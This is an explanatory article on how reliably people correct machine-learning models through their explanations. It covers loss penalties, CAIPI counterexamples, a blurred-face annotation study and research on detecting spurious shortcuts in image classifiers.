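# Reliability of human feedback on model explanations in interactive learning

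## How people correct a model through its explanations

Explanatory interactive learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in which people correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) until its answers match the labels, or correct categories, attached to thousands of examples. This procedure doesn't control how the classifier reaches its answers, so the classifier may be right most of the time for a wrong reason, relying on an input feature that should not affect the answer.

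A model can be dangerous when it relies on a feature that predicts well in the training data but not in use. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, a confounder or a spurious cue. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) cite a model intended to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients most needed care. It rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted, although pneumonia is more dangerous for them. This pattern existed in the records because asthma patients had received better care from the start, so testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

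In this literature, an explanation is a display of which parts of an input drove one prediction, such as a region of a photograph, some words in a text, or certain columns of a table. A person who sees the wrong part highlighted can object, and the developer can retrain the model on the objection. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace the idea to EluciDebug, a program that sorted work e-mail from personal e-mail, listed the words behind each decision, and let the user turn the weight of a word up or down. The method depends on the quality of the objections, because people may overlook a wrong reason or object to a sound one, and the model then trains on the mistake.

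### One turn of the loop

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) named the method explanatory interactive learning. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) later divided its loop into four stages: selecting an item, explaining the prediction, obtaining feedback and revising the model.

Teso and colleagues use the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stand in snow. The system selects an unlabelled photograph, usually one the classifier is unsure about. Training in which the model chooses what a person should label next is called active learning. The photograph shows a husky in snow. The classifier predicts "wolf", and the display highlights the snow as the explanation. The person changes the label to "husky" and marks the snow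 as irrelevant. The system then retrains the model on both corrections and shows the next photograph.

A classifier may correctly label a picture of a wolf in the snow while relying on the snow as evidence. A person who could only fix labels would have nothing to fix, and the model would go on relying on the snow. Friedrich and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary active learning, where a label can correct a model only if its answer is wrong.

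People can correct text classifiers in the same way. Ross and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from two 1990s online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, and looked at the words behind its predictions. "Church" and "service" counted towards Christianity, as expected. But "edu" counted towards atheism and "13" towards Christianity, and a person correcting the model would mark both as irrelevant. "Freedom" counted towards atheism and "friends" towards Christianity. Ross and colleagues call these two debatable, and sensible people could easily disagree about whether the model should use them.

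A correction is any change the person makes to the explanation. A mask is a correction that maps the features the model should ignore or should use. In most of the methods, people mark what the model should ignore because, according to Friedrich and colleagues, they can usually name a wrong reason more easily than they can mark out the right one. For example, ruling out snow is easier than saying which pixels make the animal a wolf.

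### A penalty on the marked features

There are two main ways to get a mask into the training. Ross and colleagues wrote it into the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L=-\sum_{n}\log p_n\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^{2}\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad s_{nd}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The index $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input features (such as pixels or words) and $k$ over the categories. The model assigns probability $\hat y_{nk}$ to category $k$ for example $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability it assigns to the correct category. Feature $d$ of example $n$ has the value $x_{nd}$, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters.

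The first sum is the standard loss for classifiers, which shrinks as the model puts more probability on the correct category.

The middle sum applies the correction. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative $s_{nd}$ measures how much the model's output would shift if that feature changed a little. Where the mask is 0, the feature adds nothing to this sum. Where the mask is 1, it adds a penalty proportional to the square of the sensitivity, so large sensitivities are penalized far more than small ones. With $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, the value that Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a sensitivity of 0.5 to one pixel of snow adds 250 to the loss, while a sensitivity of 0.1 adds only 10. Training to reduce the loss therefore reduces the model's dependence on the snow.

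The closing sum is routine. It keeps the internal numbers small, which helps a model to cope with examples it has not met before.

Developers normally choose a weight like $\lambda_1$ by checking accuracy on examples held back from training, but if those examples contain the same shortcut, the check favours a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are about equal in size. In their trials, a weight off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a weight far too high, the model ignored the labels and did no better than guessing.

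Ross and colleagues penalize the model for using marked features instead of deleting those features, because the entries in $A$ may be imprecise even when people supply them. If someone marks the wolf's ear along with the snow, the model can still use the ear but is penalized for it.

Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 96% of test digits right without the squares. With them, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the mask covered the squares and the penalty was applied, test accuracy returned to the level without squares.

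A few masks can change which rule a model learns. On a toy set of tiny coloured images that two different rules fitted equally well, masks on 50 images (0.2% of the data) were enough to switch the model from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included those images. A few mistaken masks might therefore also have a large effect.

### Counterexamples, and the steps of CAIPI

Teso and Kersting change the training data and leave the loss function unchanged. Their algorithm, CAIPI, uses an explanation method called LIME. LIME takes one input, switches pieces of it (words in a text, patches of an image) on and off, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. LIME gives only a few pieces non-zero weight, and these make up the explanation.

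1. Train the model on the few examples that have labels.
2. Select an informative example from the pool without labels.
3. Compute the model's prediction for it, and a LIME explanation of that prediction.
4. Show all three to the person. If prediction and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If the prediction is right and the explanation is wrong, the person lists the pieces that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
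5. For each listed piece, make a fixed number of copies of the example. Each copy keeps the label, but the piece takes a random value, some other value, or the value it has in another example of the same category.
6. Add the example and its copies, the counterexamples, to the training data, and train again.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the model is good enough or the budget of questions runs out.

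For the wolf in the snow, step 5 might yield three pictures of the same wolf against random backgrounds, all labeled "wolf". Snow no longer helps classify these pictures, but the animal does. Teso and Kersting tried the copying step on images of clothing with the same kind of tell-tale square in the corner. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one counterexample per training image raised that to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved with the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

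The penalty works only with differentiable models, which rules out some common types. CAIPI works with any model and any explanation method, but it enlarges the training set, and Friedrich and colleagues found that it needed considerably more corrections than the penalty did. With CAIPI, the list in step 4 can contain only pieces that the explanation has shown, so the person can't correct a shortcut that ranks just below the cut-off. If the person strikes out a relevant word by mistake, the algorithm adds several copies of the text in which that word no longer goes with the label. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when corrections are doubtful.

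### Four meanings of "reliable"

Reliable feedback can mean at least four things: people notice when a model gives a wrong reason, they correct it accurately, they agree with one another, and their corrections improve the model after retraining.

People can agree about an explanation without noticing its flaw, notice the flaw without correcting it accurately, and correct it accurately without improving the model. Suppose a model classifies a photo as a wolf, and its explanation highlights the snow around the animal. Ana and Ben both think snow is a reasonable clue to wolves and press "accept", so they agree but both miss the problem. When they see the picture again, Ana notices the problem but hurriedly draws a box that masks half the wolf along with the snow. Ben draws a perfect outline, but after the developer retrains the model on it, the model relies on the pine trees behind the wolf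 instead. Ana's inaccurate box may still improve the model if it masks enough of the snow.

In practice, people have to notice an error before they can correct it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes detecting a shortcut as a prerequisite for many of the methods that remove one, because the shortcut must be identified before it can be removed. A person's hit rate is the share of wrong reasons they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of right reasons they flag. If 16 of 40 explanations are wrong, and someone flags 12 of those 16 and 6 of the other 24, the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. Both rates are needed to judge how well someone detects errors, since a person who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. People can also miss a shortcut because the explanation doesn't show it. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and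 colleagues found that GradCAM, a popular kind of heat map, failed to highlight the corner square in an example where the model clearly depended on it.

Studies usually measure the accuracy of a correction by how much two marked regions overlap, but their formulas differ. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked people to move a box onto a face in a blurred photograph. They divided the area shared by the person's box and the true box by the area of the true box. They also measured how much of the model's box the person's box covered, which shows how far the person went along with the model. The classifier was fictitious, so they could measure accuracy without any retraining. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, use the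 Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The choice of formula matters when the regions differ in size. If the true region has 100 pixels and someone marks 400 that include all of it, the first formula gives 100% and Dice gives 40%. Participants in the face study could not resize the box, so they could not raise their score by enlarging it.

Agreement between people needs a correction for luck. Say Ana and Ben each judge 100 explanations and each flag 20 of them as wrong.

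| | Ben flags | Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 10 | 10 |
| Ana accepts | 10 | 70 |

They give the same verdict on 80 of 100, which sounds good. But two people who flagged 20 at random would both flag about 4 (0.2 × 0.2) and both accept about 64 (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

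$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If Ana and Ben had each flagged 50 explanations and still agreed on 80, chance would account for only 50 of those agreements and kappa would be 0.6. Two people with a high kappa can still both be wrong, as the two who accepted the snow were.

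Even perfect corrections do not guarantee a better model. Friedrich and colleagues tested six correction methods on photographs of skin lesions, some of which have a coloured patch beside the lesion that a model can use as a shortcut. All the masks were correct. With a version of the penalty that acts on GradCAM maps, the share of the patch area that lit up in those maps fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%. The lit share fell less in LIME explanations, which were not used in training, from 63.6% to 34.7%. With the patches penalised, the heat maps also pointed to dark image corners, a shortcut nobody had known about.

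Satriani and colleagues found that corrections usually improved a model's explanations but lowered its accuracy. They trained a network to classify 1,830 photographs of single people as men or women, and corrected it with outlines of the person so that it would stop using the background. They tried CAIPI, the penalty and a mixture of the two, in 22 settings. Compared with the uncorrected model, the overlap between heat map and person, measured by the Dice score, rose in 18 settings, and accuracy fell in 20. In the setting with the best Dice score, overlap rose from 0.316 to 0.502 while accuracy dropped from 74.6% to 66.1%. On so small a dataset, a difference of a point or two may be noise, but a drop of more than eight points is harder to dismiss. A claim that corrections "improved the model" therefore needs to specify whether they improved its explanations or its accuracy.

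### Corrections from a user who never errs

For the skin lesions and the photographs of men and women, the corrections came from existing outlines, which a program supplied during training in place of a person. Researchers have normally tested these methods with such simulated users. Teso and Kersting state that they assume the corrections in their simulations are correct and complete. Friedrich and colleagues observed in 2022 that earlier work had tried only correct feedback, and they added trials with deliberately incomplete and irrelevant masks. Satriani and colleagues were still using existing outlines in 2026.

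Researchers have decent reasons to simulate users instead of studying real ones. Teso and colleagues list the work of recruiting participants, the pitfalls of study design, and the engineering needed to update a model quickly from a person's answers. Simulated users also allow a fair comparison between algorithms, because every method gets the same input. But a simulated user identifies every wrong reason, marks it exactly and is always consistent, so three of the four kinds of reliability are guaranteed by design and only the effect on the model remains to be measured. Teso and colleagues warn that corrections from people, especially non-experts, will contain errors. They expect these errors to matter more than errors in labels, because an explanation carries more information than a label.

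Sometimes even the reference answers were generated automatically. To identify the words that truly matter in the atheism and Christianity posts, Teso and Kersting used a feature-selection procedure that kept about a fifth of the vocabulary. Their simulated user struck out words based on that list, and no person judged whether "freedom" or "friends" was relevant. Separately, 17 students filled in a questionnaire on trust, but they corrected no explanations.

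## Lay people correcting the region an image classifier relied on

In the blurred-face study, Pesenti and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people. The researchers ran the study twice, with 359 participants in Experiment 1 and 354 in Experiment 2, all recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. They chose faces because anyone can recognise one, so the results show how well people without special knowledge can correct an explanation when the subject is familiar.

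### Forty blurred photographs

The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection that includes outlines of the objects in its pictures. Each showed one face, unobstructed and turned towards the camera, under a heavy blur. A blue box over the photograph served as the explanation, because participants believed that an artificial intelligence model had placed it to show where the model had found the face.

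Participants had six seconds per picture. They could press a button to confirm the box, or click on the picture to move it as often as they liked in that time. Pesenti and colleagues told them to move the box if it could be better placed, "even slightly", and to put accuracy before speed. Participants did six practice pictures and then 40 real ones. Three people who got five randomly drawn pictures right would each win £10.

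The boxes were made for the study and did not come from a real model. Each correct box exactly matched the outline from the collection. The researchers placed the wrong boxes by hand so that each covered either a quarter of the face region or none of it. In Experiment 1, 24 of the 40 boxes were correct, 8 covered a quarter and 8 covered none, so the fictional model was right 60% of the time.

Pesenti and colleagues adapted the task from one by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, and added the blur because obvious answers might have hidden any bias. To include both easy and hard pictures, they had 19 people work through a larger set in a pilot, then chose the easy pictures from those with the best results and the hard ones from those with the worst.

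### How close people came

In symbols, the study's two overlap measures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{|B_{\text{person}}\cap B_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|},\qquad \text{agreement}=\frac{|B_{\text{person}}\cap B_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Here $B$ is a box, $\cap$ is the overlap of two boxes, and the bars denote area. The three boxes on a picture were always the same size, so both measures run from 0 to 1, and accuracy equals the Dice score. Overlap falls quickly when a box shifts. A box placed a tenth of its width too far right and a tenth of its height too low covers only 81% of the face region (0.9 × 0.9).

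Accuracy in Experiment 1 averaged about 0.76. It was 0.88 on easy pictures and 0.62 on hard ones. It was 0.80 when the model's box was right and 0.69 when the box was wrong. Experiment 2 had two sessions of 40 pictures. The second session was the same for everyone, and accuracy in that session averaged 0.78.

Agreement with wrong boxes was low, at 0.18 in Experiment 1 and 0.31 in the second session of Experiment 2, which means that people did not simply accept the model's mistakes. These figures overstate how far people followed the model, because some wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. A person who put every box exactly on the face would still have scored 0.125 in Experiment 1 and about 0.19 in Experiment 2, where more of the wrong boxes were near misses. Anchoring, a shift of a person's judgment towards the answer the model has shown, can explain at most part of the small remainder,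 since ordinary imprecision would also leave some boxes overlapping the model's.

Evidence is mixed on whether a near miss, which looks almost plausible, is harder to correct than a box in the wrong corner. In the pilot for Experiment 1, accuracy on hard pictures was 0.41 when the box covered a quarter of the face and 0.63 when it covered none. In another pilot, with 20 people, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.64.

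### Right boxes that people spoiled

People made correct boxes less accurate by moving them. These boxes started with a perfect overlap with the face of 1.00, which anyone could have kept by pressing "confirm", but overlap fell to 0.80 after people's changes. Most of the loss came from hard pictures, where overlap fell to 0.67, compared with 0.92 on easy pictures.

The average doesn't show how people moved the box. It would be about 0.81 if everyone had shifted the box by a tenth of its width and height, and 0.80 if a fifth of the people had moved it completely off the face while the rest confirmed it. The false alarm rate would be 100% in the first case, with mostly harmless consequences, and 20% in the second. The instruction to move the box for even a slight improvement probably encouraged small shifts.

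Pesenti and colleagues call the quality of the feedback generally satisfactory. A useful yardstick is what the model's boxes would have scored had nobody touched them. They don't make that comparison, and the arithmetic in the rest of this part is not theirs, although it uses only their published averages and picture counts. In Experiment 1 the untouched boxes averaged

$$0.6\times1+0.2\times0.25+0.2\times0=0.65$$

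and the same holds for the easy and the hard pictures taken separately, because both had the same mix of right and wrong boxes.

| Boxes in Experiment 1 | Overlap with the face before feedback | Overlap after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| On easy pictures | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| On hard pictures | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Right | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.125 | 0.69 |

Feedback improved the boxes by 0.11 overall, and the whole gain came from the easy pictures. On hard pictures, people improved wrong boxes about as much as they damaged correct ones, and the result was slightly worse than no feedback. The second session of Experiment 2 gave nearly the same result on hard pictures, with 0.66 after feedback against 0.675 before. Each case included only 20 hard pictures, mostly the same ones, so the difference could depend on which photographs the researchers picked, and the safe conclusion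 is that feedback on hard pictures brought no gain.

The balance between repair and damage depends on how often the model is right. Let $q$ be the share of right boxes. Before feedback the average overlap is $q+0.125(1-q)$, and after feedback it is $0.80q+0.69(1-q)$. The two are equal when

$$0.20\,q=0.565\,(1-q),\qquad q=\frac{0.565}{0.765}\approx0.74$$

So feedback of this quality would improve the boxes only if fewer than about 74% of them were already right, and would make them worse above that point. With 90% right, the average would fall from 0.91 to 0.79. The break-even point is about 76% in Experiment 2. Splitting Experiment 1 by difficulty gives roughly 90% for easy pictures and 56% for hard ones.

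These percentages are the share of explanations that are right, not the share of labels. A classifier that relies on a bad shortcut may therefore label 95% of its photographs correctly and still have many explanations for people to correct. The danger comes later, when most of the explanations are already sound and the developer keeps asking for corrections.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that people would spoil correct boxes at the same rate when nearly all the boxes were correct, although they might start to confirm more readily. The opening session of Experiment 2 offers a rough check, because the share of correct boxes there was 40%, 60% or 80% depending on the group. If people had treated correct and wrong boxes as they did in Experiment 1, agreement in the three groups would have been 0.43, 0.55 and 0.68. The measured values were 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70. The rates therefore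 look stable up to 80%, a range that includes the break-even point, although the pictures and the mix of wrong boxes differed between the experiments.

The calculation also assumes that the wrong boxes are as wrong as in Experiment 1. If a model's mistakes were milder, there would be less to repair and the break-even point would come sooner. The calculation counts only trials with a usable answer and uses one person's correction for each picture, unadjusted. If several people corrected each picture, averaging their boxes would partly cancel errors in different directions and could produce a better box than any one person's.

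The largest assumption is that overlap measures what matters. A box that has slipped by a tenth of its width may do no harm when a developer trains on it. If small slips were the main source of the loss, an easy remedy would be to ignore small moves. No wrong box in these experiments covered more than a quarter of the face, so any real repair required a large move and would still be counted. Whether this remedy would work depends on how far people moved boxes that were already correct, which the averages don't show.

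### Whether the order of the mistakes matters

The algorithm that selects the pictures also determines whether a person sees the model's mistakes early or late. The order in which people see information can bias their judgment, which psychologists call an order effect. In a primacy effect, people give too much weight to early information, and in a recency effect, they give too much to late information. If someone saw twenty good boxes followed by twenty bad ones, a primacy effect would lead her to keep trusting the model after it had started to fail, while a recency effect would leave her with a lower opinion of it than its overall record deserved.

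Developers could deal with bias within a session by shuffling the pictures, but if bias carried over between sessions, they would have to recruit new people after every model update.

The main evidence for concern came from Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They gave students 30 cooking videos from an imaginary restaurant and nine kitchen rules, such as a limit on how many days a week staff may use pineapple, and asked which rules the staff had followed. Students had a search tool in which they chose an action, an object and a place, and a real activity-recognition model sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, such as carrots, four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples, and one checked that students were paying attention.

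The researchers showed some students the rules that exposed the model's strengths first, and showed others the rules that exposed its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the stretches of video behind the model's answer, the combinations of action, object and place it had detected there, and its confidence in each component. Of 116 students, 110 passed the attention check.

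Students who saw the model's strengths first got more of the rules wrong. The effect was statistically significant but modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors, excluding variation due to the other factors (F(1,106) = 6.55, partial η² = 0.058). Nourani and colleagues attribute it to automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated system even when it errs. Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underrated the model on the components it recognised well. The model recognised these components with more than 92% accuracy, according to an earlier account of the experiment by Nourani, Rahman and colleagues (2020), *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI*.

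Students who had explanations made about as many errors as students who didn't. When the researchers asked them to predict how the model would classify new frames, both groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the students with explanations were more confident. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing people explanations of a model's predictions will make their corrections reliable.

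Nourani and colleagues call the effect anchoring bias, but they measured the lasting influence of a first impression of the model, not a pull towards one particular answer on the screen. Fatigue might also have contributed. Students needed about 20 minutes for the rules, and those who saw the model's strengths first reached the four awkward rules last, when they were most likely to be tired or bored. The experiment cannot separate the effects of fatigue or boredom from those of misplaced trust.

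Pesenti and colleagues object that the kitchen task has little in common with correcting a model. The students chose which videos to inspect, whereas in explanatory interactive learning the algorithm chooses, and the students could not correct the model's output. Both objections seem sound. When people write their own searches, the order of the rules only loosely determines when they see mistakes. Students who can only read the model's answers also have a reason to trust them, since checking means watching more videos, while participants in the face study had to look at each photograph anyway. However, the kitchen study used a real model with real errors, which the face study did not.

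### Early mistakes, late mistakes and an imaginary update

In Experiment 1, Pesenti and colleagues showed all participants the same 40 pictures with the same boxes and varied only the order between groups. One group saw the model improve, with 40% of the boxes right in the first half of the session and 80% in the second. Another saw it get worse, from 80% to 40%. The third saw a steady 60%.

The order of right and wrong boxes hardly affected the quality of the corrections. Accuracy was 0.76 in the improving and worsening groups and 0.75 in the steady group. The gap between right and wrong boxes was slightly narrower in the worsening group (0.79 against 0.70) than in the steady group (0.80 against 0.67). The researchers suggest that people in the worsening group saw most of the wrong boxes after some practice, but say the difference may be noise.

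They did find one effect, which they read as primacy. On hard pictures with wrong boxes, agreement with the model was 0.19 in the group that had seen most of the mistakes early and 0.24 in each of the other two groups. On easy pictures, all three groups were between 0.13 and 0.15. So people who had watched the model fail at the start went along with it less when they couldn't make out the face themselves, mostly when the wrong box covered part of the face. This points in the same direction as the kitchen study, but the difference is only 0.05. With about 13,000 usable answers, a difference this small can be statistically significant and still have little practical effect on a training set.

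After the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the model worked well and was predictable, reliable and better than a novice. The three averages were 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13, so the early failures had no apparent effect on the ratings.

Experiment 2 tested whether impressions carry over between sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds, believing that the model was learning from all users' feedback. In the next session, every group saw the same pictures in the same order, with 60% of the boxes correct.

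People who had just worked with the 80% model did not trust the new boxes more than the others did, which suggests that first impressions did not last. Agreement in the second session was 0.63 for those who had started with the worst model, 0.62 for the middle group and 0.61 for those who had started with the best, and the differences were not significant. Accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups. On wrong boxes, accuracy was 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70 respectively, a significant difference, but the researchers again warn that it may be noise. Trust ratings barely differed.

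Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that the model has changed, which would mean that developers can keep the same annotators as long as they announce each update. Their data fit a simpler explanation equally well: participants may never have formed much of an expectation and just looked for the face in each picture. That would also explain why they behaved so consistently whether 40% or 80% of the boxes were right. A group that heard no announcement of an update could help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

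In both experiments, the researchers shuffled the pictures once for each group and showed them to everyone in the group in that order, so each order condition was tested with only one sequence. A small difference between groups might therefore come from which picture happened to follow which. This makes the primacy result less secure than its p-value suggests. The absence of any large effect seems safer, because three quite different sequences gave almost the same accuracy.

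### What the set-up leaves open

The six-second limit makes these corrections hastier than most annotation work. In Experiment 1 the researchers discarded 7% to 8% of the answers because people had done nothing or were still adjusting the box when time ran out. Time pressure may also increase anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports a stronger pull towards the AI's estimate when people were under time pressure than when they were not. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) kept time pressure out of the kitchen task to spare participants additional stress. If pressure does strengthen anchoring, people with more time might agree even less with wrong boxes than the participants in the face study did, and they might also spoil fewer right ones.

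The true boxes come from the sharp photographs, but participants saw only blurred versions, so their low score on hard pictures is partly due to detail they could not see. Someone correcting a real classifier would normally see the picture clearly and would probably place a box on a face far more accurately. The break-even point of 74% is therefore likely to be too low for an easy task on sharp images. It may be more accurate for images that are inherently hard to read, such as some medical scans, but the study did not include any.

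The participants were also a favourable sample because Prolific had approved at least 98% of their previous work and they could earn a bonus. But they were paid £1 or £1.30 for the session and would never use the model. A radiologist or a user sorting her own mail would have more reason to care about the result.

No one trained a model on the corrections, so their effect on a classifier is unknown. A mask made from a box that covers 76% of a face might work nearly as well as a perfect one, or the missing part might matter.

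The task left out what may be the hardest step for people, which is working out what the model should rely on and suspecting when it relies on something else. Every picture contained a face, and the instructions said to put the box around the face and nowhere else. Participants only had to find the face and click on it, yet on the hard pictures their corrections were no better than the boxes they started with.

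## Users looking for a shortcut that nobody has told them about

Unlike the participants in the face study, someone correcting a real classifier may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images.

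She could miss the problem for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. If the explanation doesn't show the tag, a better explanation method would help. If she sees the tag highlighted but doesn't recognise it as a wrong reason, she needs information about the data. If she ignores the explanation and judges the model by whether its answers look right, she needs a task that makes her use the explanation.

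### Shortcuts that the explanation does not show

Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which features a model should not rely on. Their three image tasks were estimating a child's stage of bone growth from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of one category in each task, such as the pre-puberty group for the hand X-rays. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the researchers class the blur as not visible.

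They then measured how far each model relied on the planted signal:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x+s)=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, $x+s$ is the same image with the signal added, and $c$ is the category that carried the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and 90 of them switch to pre-puberty when the researchers add the tag. The score is then 0.9. The researchers treated a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 on all three signals.

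Next they drew heat maps with four methods and compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods on the hand X-rays.

| Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map against an ideal map that lights up only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
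| Flawed against clean model, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Flawed against clean model, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps showed the tag when the image contained it, but barely showed the blur. This makes sense because a heat map shows which parts of the image the model relied on, and the blur changes how the background looks.

On images without the tag, the engineer would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. The flawed and clean models did produce different maps for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut, and this seems right in practice. The engineer has no clean model to compare with, and two clean models trained separately would probably also give somewhat different maps. *Explainer Divergence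 Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it scores explanation methods by comparing models with and without the shortcut. Both claims can be true, since a program with access to both kinds of model may find a difference that a person with one model can't see.

A later method searches for the shortcut in the training data instead. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model relied on a red patch in the training photographs of sheep, and it classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. GradCAM could not show the patch because it was not in the misclassified photograph. The researchers found that the training images with the most influence on the mistake were of sheep with the patch, and a map of the influential pixels highlighted it.

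Some shortcuts are invisible to people, so users cannot draw a mask around them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted a patient's race from medical images, although human experts could not see any sign of it.

Heat maps can also cause false alarms. The clean models' maps highlighted the tag too, with a similarity to the ideal tag-only map of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. In explanatory interactive learning, marking such a tag as irrelevant probably does little harm, because penalizing a feature that the model doesn't use should change little. But a user who is deciding whether a hospital should use the model may reject a sound one.

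### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants to find out how people interpret these explanations. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the field, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The researchers explicitly warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave a reason.

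The explanations were of three kinds. SmoothGrad, a heat-map method, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. TCAV estimates how strongly the model's score for a category depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, for which someone has supplied example images. Influence functions pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. A control condition showed the predictions alone. The median ratings were:

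| Explanation | Clean model, unwarned | Clean model, warned | Flawed model, unwarned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the flawed model without a warning, and only the users of concept scores rejected it when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations help with a visible shortcut only if the user already knows about it.

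In the table, the flawed model's median rating was one point below the clean model's for both heat maps and concept scores, with or without a warning. The warning lowered concept-score users' median ratings by a point for both models, so it may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. For heat maps, the warning changed neither median, so not knowing about the shortcut can't have been the only obstacle.

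These ratings don't show how many people found the shortcut, a number that would predict the quality of corrections. One person may give a 2 out of general distrust, and another may spot the planted shortcut and still give a 3.

Concept scores also require someone to think of the right concept. On the hand X-rays, the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no significant sign that a model relied on the tag, and only a test of the tag itself showed this. The researchers also examined ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

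Newer correction studies often include a warning about shortcuts in their instructions. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the task description explains shortcuts with the example of wolves in snow and asks people to mark visual concepts that don't focus on the correct object. People see the ten image patches that best match each concept, which makes a recurring background easier to notice. This is a sensible way to collect corrections, but it tests users who have been warned, and a person sorting photographs at work may never have heard of shortcuts.

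### People who judge a model by its answers

An earlier experiment tested whether people use explanations at all when they can also see the model's answers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They saw images of four dogs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map. They then rated whether the model was ready to be sold, again from 1 to 5, and gave their main reason.

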